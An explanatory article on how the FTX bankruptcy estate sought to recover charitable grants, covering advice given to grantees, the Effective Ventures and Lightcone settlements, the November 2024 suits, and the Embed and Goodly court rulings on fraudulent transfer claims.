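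In December, Kovite said that Open Philanthropy's legal team was compiling a list of lawyers, and by May 2024 Open Philanthropy had a page of resources for affected charities. Her early suggestion that grantees hold off on paying for legal advice made sense for a weekend when there was little to advise on, but it would have been bad advice once a grantee had received a letter.

Very little is public about what Effective Ventures, or the Centre for Effective Altruism that it then housed, told grantees or their own projects to do with FTX money. Effective Ventures had also received FTX money. Its UK charity settled with the estate after taking independent legal advice, according to a regulator's report that Habryka quoted. The Centre's community health team offered to help people who received a subpoena find a lawyer, but could not give legal advice. Forum users reported that the EA Infrastructure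 Fund, an Effective Ventures project, had paused grantmaking and some payments on grants already approved, and that they could not find a public explanation.

There were good legal reasons for saying little. Kovite repeatedly told forum users to assume that FTX's lawyers would read their comments, and what a recipient knew could matter to a defence. But because so little was said, small grantees had to organise themselves. When Hnyk (2023) asked in September whether anyone had found a US lawyer or a support group, a member of an existing Slack group replied that the group had made no real progress. Hnyk later started a Discord group as the estate's lawyers began working through smaller claims.

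### When the deadline passed

In *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*, written on 3 January, Kovite (2025) said that grantees should be safe from clawback suits unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed a tolling agreement. Neither a demand letter nor negotiations over it extended the deadline. She suggested that grantees check their own position with a lawyer. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the law there might still allow a claim for up to six years, but doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers to pursue a small grant.

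Kovite's early warning about demand letters proved accurate. By May 2024, she knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received one. She was also right that the process would take years. The 90-day dividing line was the least reliable part of the guidance, because the estate could challenge older grants as fraudulent transfers and did so in court.

The advice to wait is harder to judge. It worked out well for small grantees whom the estate never sued, but nobody could have known in November 2022 which grantees those would be. Habryka recalled that every lawyer he interviewed advised waiting to respond until it was clearer whether the estate could settle claims, and he later called that advice "kind of a mistake".

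## What did the estate recover, and what has the court decided?

By May 2024 the estate had recovered about $70 million in donations from more than 50 non-profits without suing them, according to Cleary, the court's examiner. The estate's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had listed over 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX group. It and a smaller firm, Landis Rath & Cobb, contacted the more than 300 non-profits that had received a combined $200 million or more. Roughly one in six therefore returned some money, and together they returned about a third of what the 300 had received.

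The lawyers started with the largest donations, moved on to the next largest, and worked with Landis on the smaller ones. They decided that the very smallest were not worth pursuing, because the costs would probably exceed the money recovered. Kovite told grantees this but could not tell them the cutoff.

### Settlements and requests for information

Effective Ventures, then the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and other projects, repaid all it had received from FTX in 2022. It announced in late 2023 that its US and UK charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, with about $22.5 million coming from the US charity and $4,246,503 from the UK charity. The dates suggest that the examiner's $70 million includes these payments, which would make up about 38% of it.

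In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the US charity had received in 2018 and 2019. This was probably a small concession. A commenter in a forum thread started by Habryka noted that the 2018 payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and that Alameda's insolvency was much less certain then. Effective Ventures got no discount on the 2022 money, although the law firm it hired to investigate found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures could afford to settle because the money it used came either from FTX originally or from a donor who agreed to this use.

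The settlement also helped people who had received FTX money through the US charity. When the estate asked the court to approve the deal, it said that suing many of the smaller recipients would cost too much and that they might have extra defences, probably meaning section 550(b), which protects some later recipients. Effective Ventures had also now covered all the FTX money from 2022, and the estate could not collect it twice.

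Bankruptcy rules let an estate demand documents from outsiders before it decides whether to sue. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), the estate asked the court that October to let it subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The estate said FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022, and it wanted records of the payments and any contracts. It was not yet claiming the money.

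The estate had also sued some of the people who ran FTX's giving. It alleged that the FTX Foundation and a Bahamian non-profit called Latona took more than $71 million from FTX and Alameda accounts to invest in life sciences companies and donate to them. The defendants included Nick Beckstead, who led the foundation, and Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former employee. Cleary reported that the estate had settled with every defendant except Bankman-Fried by May 2024.

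### The suit against Lightcone

On 13 May 2024, the estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and Lightcone Infrastructure for about $5 million. Lightcone runs the discussion site LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and was legally a project of CFAR when it received the money. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists five FTX companies as plaintiffs, including North Dimension, which was supposedly an electronics retailer.

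About $1 million of the claim was a deposit that FTX had covered for a property purchase. Habryka said that Lightcone never owned this money, which an escrow company was holding for the sale. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the deposit was due to be returned. The escrow company tried to reach North Dimension at its usual address but couldn't, and it still had the money when the estate sued Lightcone for it.

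The other $4 million was grants, almost all of which Lightcone had spent. Habryka offered the estate about $700,000, a large part of Lightcone's assets and cash, and the estate refused without a counteroffer. A forum commenter calculated that this was about 17.5 cents on the dollar, and added that Lightcone's ability to pay was weak evidence of whether the offer was fair if the deal would also release the other defendants.

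Relations were already poor by then. The estate complained that its messages in 2023 had gone unanswered, and Habryka agreed that he had ignored some of them, on his lawyers' advice. He had also tried to raise money to return to the estate. Open Philanthropy declined to fund a settlement, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone's other main supporter, gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing debts.

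In July the defence asked the court to dismiss the suit as "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). The two sides settled within a few months, apparently before the court ruled. Habryka gave the terms in Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. The estate got $1.7 million, which he described as around half of what Lightcone had received. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, and from the fund's parent organisation. Tallinn planned to halve his future donations to Lightcone until he had held back $1.29 million.

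Lightcone spent another 15% of its FTX funding on lawyers, so the case cost it and its backers more than $2 million in total, about three times the offer the estate had turned down. It still paid a much smaller share of its FTX funding than Effective Ventures, which settled without a lawsuit. Because both had received their 2022 grants within months of the bankruptcy and neither had an obvious legal advantage, the most likely explanation is that Effective Ventures had the money and Lightcone did not.

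### The suits of November 2024

The estate filed many lawsuits just before its deadline of 11 November 2024. The Block's *FTX sues exploiter who filed bankruptcy claim, Scaramucci, Storybook Brawl developers* (2024) reported about 25, and White counted over thirty in *Not just one bad apple*. Most of the defendants were crypto businesses, political groups and associates of FTX. Five had received philanthropic grants, and the estate sought about $3.7 million from them in total.

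| Recipient | Purpose | Amount at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | Effective altruism projects | $26.8 million | Repaid in full, 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | AI safety | At least $6.5 million | Estate sought records, October 2023 |
| CFAR and Lightcone | Online forums and offices | About $5 million | Sued May 2024, settled for $1.7 million |
| SecureBio | Preventing pandemics | $1.2 million | Sued November 2024 |
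| On Ten Productions | Film on the origins of COVID-19 | $750,000 | Sued November 2024 |
| Goodly Labs | AI tools for decision-making | $685,000 | Sued November 2024, main claims going ahead |
| Nonlinear | Charity grantmaking, later AI safety | About $570,000 | Sued November 2024 |
| Manifold Markets | Prediction markets that pay out to charity | $508,000 | Sued November 2024 |

The estate's lawyers reused the same passage in several of these complaints, saying that very little of FTX Philanthropy's money had directly helped the needy and that the largest donations went to associates of FTX insiders in the effective altruism movement. White agreed, and thought much of the money had simply enriched Bankman-Fried's friends. She also found that the estate had wrongly said in one complaint that On Ten never made its film. On Ten released a 90-minute documentary in 2024.

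Neither point matters much to the legal claim, because even a good film for the public gives the debtor nothing in return. The passage may have been more useful for persuading a judge that the donations were for show.

Goodly fought its case, and the court's ruling is the most detailed so far on how these laws apply to an FTX grant. Much less has been reported publicly about the other four. White does not mention the Center for AI Safety among the defendants.

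### Why sue if customers would be repaid in full?

The court had approved FTX's bankruptcy plan on 7 October 2024, about a month before these suits. The estate had said that customers would get all their money back, meaning the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy filing. A witness told the court that FTX "never had the crypto" to return customers' actual coins, according to Blockworks' *Judge approves FTX bankruptcy plan*. Someone with one bitcoin on the exchange was owed less than $17,000, although bitcoin was trading above $60,000 when the judge approved the plan. Many customers were therefore much worse off than if they had got their coins back.

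FTX and Alameda agreed to pay $12.7 billion to settle a case brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator. The regulator said it would leave all of the money to creditors, according to Blockworks' *FTX, Alameda to pay $12.7B in CFTC settlement per court*. In July 2025, according to the case summary in Law360's *FTX Trading Ltd*, the bankruptcy plan was worth about $16 billion, and unfinished lawsuits could still significantly change what creditors received.

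Repaying creditors in full did not give grantees a defence either, because a fraudulent transfer claim depends on the debtor's intent or finances when it made the grant. Section 550 of the US Bankruptcy Code requires a recovery to be "for the benefit of the estate", so a grantee could argue that nobody was left to benefit. But that argument would be hard to win while creditors could still receive more.

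The grant suits were too small to help creditors much, though. Winning all five would have added about 0.02% to a $16 billion plan before legal fees, or roughly $2 for a creditor expecting $10,000. Other sums were much larger, such as the $1.76 billion claim against Binance. In June 2026 the court let the trust cut its reserve for disputed claims by $600 million (Sullivan, 2026, *FTX Trust Cleared For $600M Disputed Claim Fund Reduction*), more than 160 times the value of the five suits.

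The estate probably sued more because of the deadline than because it needed the money. If it had waited, it could have lost its claims, while the filing fee in the Lightcone case was only $350. It could file first and decide later how hard to fight. In July 2025, for example, the trust agreed to drop six suits over $28.75 million in political donations.

The trust also tried to block a donation by one of its creditors. In January 2026 the court ruled that the trust had no credible basis for stopping Rheingans-Yoo from sending $650,000 of the bonus he was owed to 1Day Sooner, a non-profit with ties to effective altruism, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026). The trust, which also faced sanctions over its conduct, appealed to the federal district court in Delaware. *FTX Trust To Appeal Loss On Ch. 11 Charity Claim Dispute* (Lever,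 2026) gives the filing date as 23 January, and the appeal appears to be undecided.

### The Embed ruling

A case about Embed, a small firm that processed share trades, gave grantees some reason for hope. The FTX group bought Embed in September 2022 for about $237 million and promised some Embed staff another $63.5 million in bonuses. Embed's accounts that March had shown $25,000 in net revenue. After the bankruptcy, the highest bid for the company was $1 million, from its founder.

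The estate sued Embed's former shareholders and executives, arguing that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had bought the company to make FTX look as if it was growing, which helped them hide the fraud. Judge John Dorsey of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware dismissed the actual fraud claims in his October 2024 *Memorandum Opinion*. He said that such a scheme might well support these claims, but that the complaint had to explain how buying Embed furthered it. The estate had instead alleged that the insiders wanted to expand into ordinary shares and make themselves richer.

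The estate also argued that the court could infer fraud because FTX was insolvent and had overpaid. Dorsey disagreed. Those two facts are the test for constructive fraud, and if they also proved intent, there would be no difference between the two kinds of claim.

Dorsey also rejected the defendants' argument that the companies suing them had never owned the money because it was stolen from customers of FTX.com. He reasoned that the bankruptcy plan pooled the debtors' property, and that courts presume money in a mixed account under a debtor's control belongs to the debtor. The same argument would probably fail for a grantee paid directly from such an account.

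### Whose money did Goodly receive?

Goodly also asked the court to dismiss the case against it. On 27 February 2026, Chief Judge Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware mostly refused. She had to assume that the trust's allegations were true and decide whether they would be enough to win. She did not decide whether they were true, and Goodly can still contest them with evidence.

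Goodly's first argument was that no bankrupt company had paid it. In its own complaint, the trust named FTX Philanthropy, which was not in bankruptcy, as the source of both the $500,000 and $185,000 payments. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that a transfer by a company outside the bankruptcy does not create this kind of liability.

Owens distinguished the earlier case because the plaintiff there, unlike the FTX trust, had not given enough facts to suggest that a debtor's property had changed hands. The trust alleged that the same insiders controlled FTX Philanthropy and the debtors, that most of the charity's money came from mixed Alameda and customer funds, and that the charity shut down when FTX did. It also alleged that the money for each grant went from the debtors to FTX Philanthropy and on to Goodly the same day. On those facts, the court could treat the two steps as one payment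 from the debtors to Goodly.

The same facts could also make FTX Philanthropy an "alter ego" of the debtors, meaning it was so bound up with them that a court can ignore the legal separation. The trust had not used the term in its complaint, but Owens said she could infer the theory from the facts. Goodly reserved the right to argue that the trust cannot use the doctrine to claim property in this way. Owens assumed for now that it can, so the question is still open.

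If the trust proves either theory, being paid by FTX Philanthropy will protect grantees much less than it seemed to in 2022, and they will probably also lose the section 550(b) defence. If the money for a grant had sat in FTX Philanthropy's account for several weeks, the trust might find the one-payment argument harder to make and have to rely more on the alter ego theory.

### How could a gift to charity further a fraud?

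Goodly's second argument, which had worked in the Embed case, was that the trust had not connected these two grants to the fraud.

Owens found a connection between the donations and the fraud. The trust had alleged that the insiders used the debtors' money for donations that improved their public image. She reasoned that a good image helped hide the fraud and encouraged people to invest in FTX and do business with it. This helped the company grow, and Bankman-Fried allegedly planned to use that growth to fill the hole in its accounts. She accepted that a charitable donation can have a legitimate business purpose, but said nothing in the complaint suggested that these donations had one.

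The two rulings are consistent, because the estate had described an ordinary business motive for buying Embed but none for the grants to Goodly. Still, Owens was more generous to the plaintiff than Dorsey had been. She acknowledged that the complaint did not explicitly explain how a good public image helped the fraud, and supplied the explanation herself. Dorsey had refused to rely on an explanation that appeared in the estate's briefs but not in its complaint.

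Her reasoning also depends on the combined effect of all FTX's donations. The $185,000 paid to a little-known non-profit 25 days before the bankruptcy filing probably did little for Bankman-Fried's reputation. Goodly could argue this at trial and present evidence of why the foundation's staff chose the project. The trust could answer that the donations helped his reputation as a group and that it should not have to show what each one added.

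Even if Goodly won on intent, it would still face the constructive fraud claims. Its only argument against those claims, according to the ruling, was that the money had not belonged to the debtors. It has not yet contested whether the debtors were solvent or got anything of value for the grants.

### Where innocence did help

Goodly did win on one of the trust's claims, unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Under Delaware law, the trust had to show that Goodly had no justification for keeping the money. That usually requires showing that there was wrongdoing or a mistake at the time of the transfer, or that the recipient was so closely aligned with the wrongdoer that it should give up the benefit.

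The trust had alleged nothing to suggest that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong in accepting the donations. The trust relied on an earlier case in which the court let an unjust enrichment claim go ahead on the same facts as a fraudulent transfer claim. Owens pointed out that the defendants in that case had not argued they were innocent, so the court had not considered the question.

She dismissed the claim but gave the trust 30 days to ask for permission to amend it. To revive it, the trust would need facts about what Goodly itself knew or did. It is not clear from public reports whether the trust tried, or how far the rest of the case has progressed. The trust can still seek the full $685,000 from Goodly through the fraudulent transfer claims.
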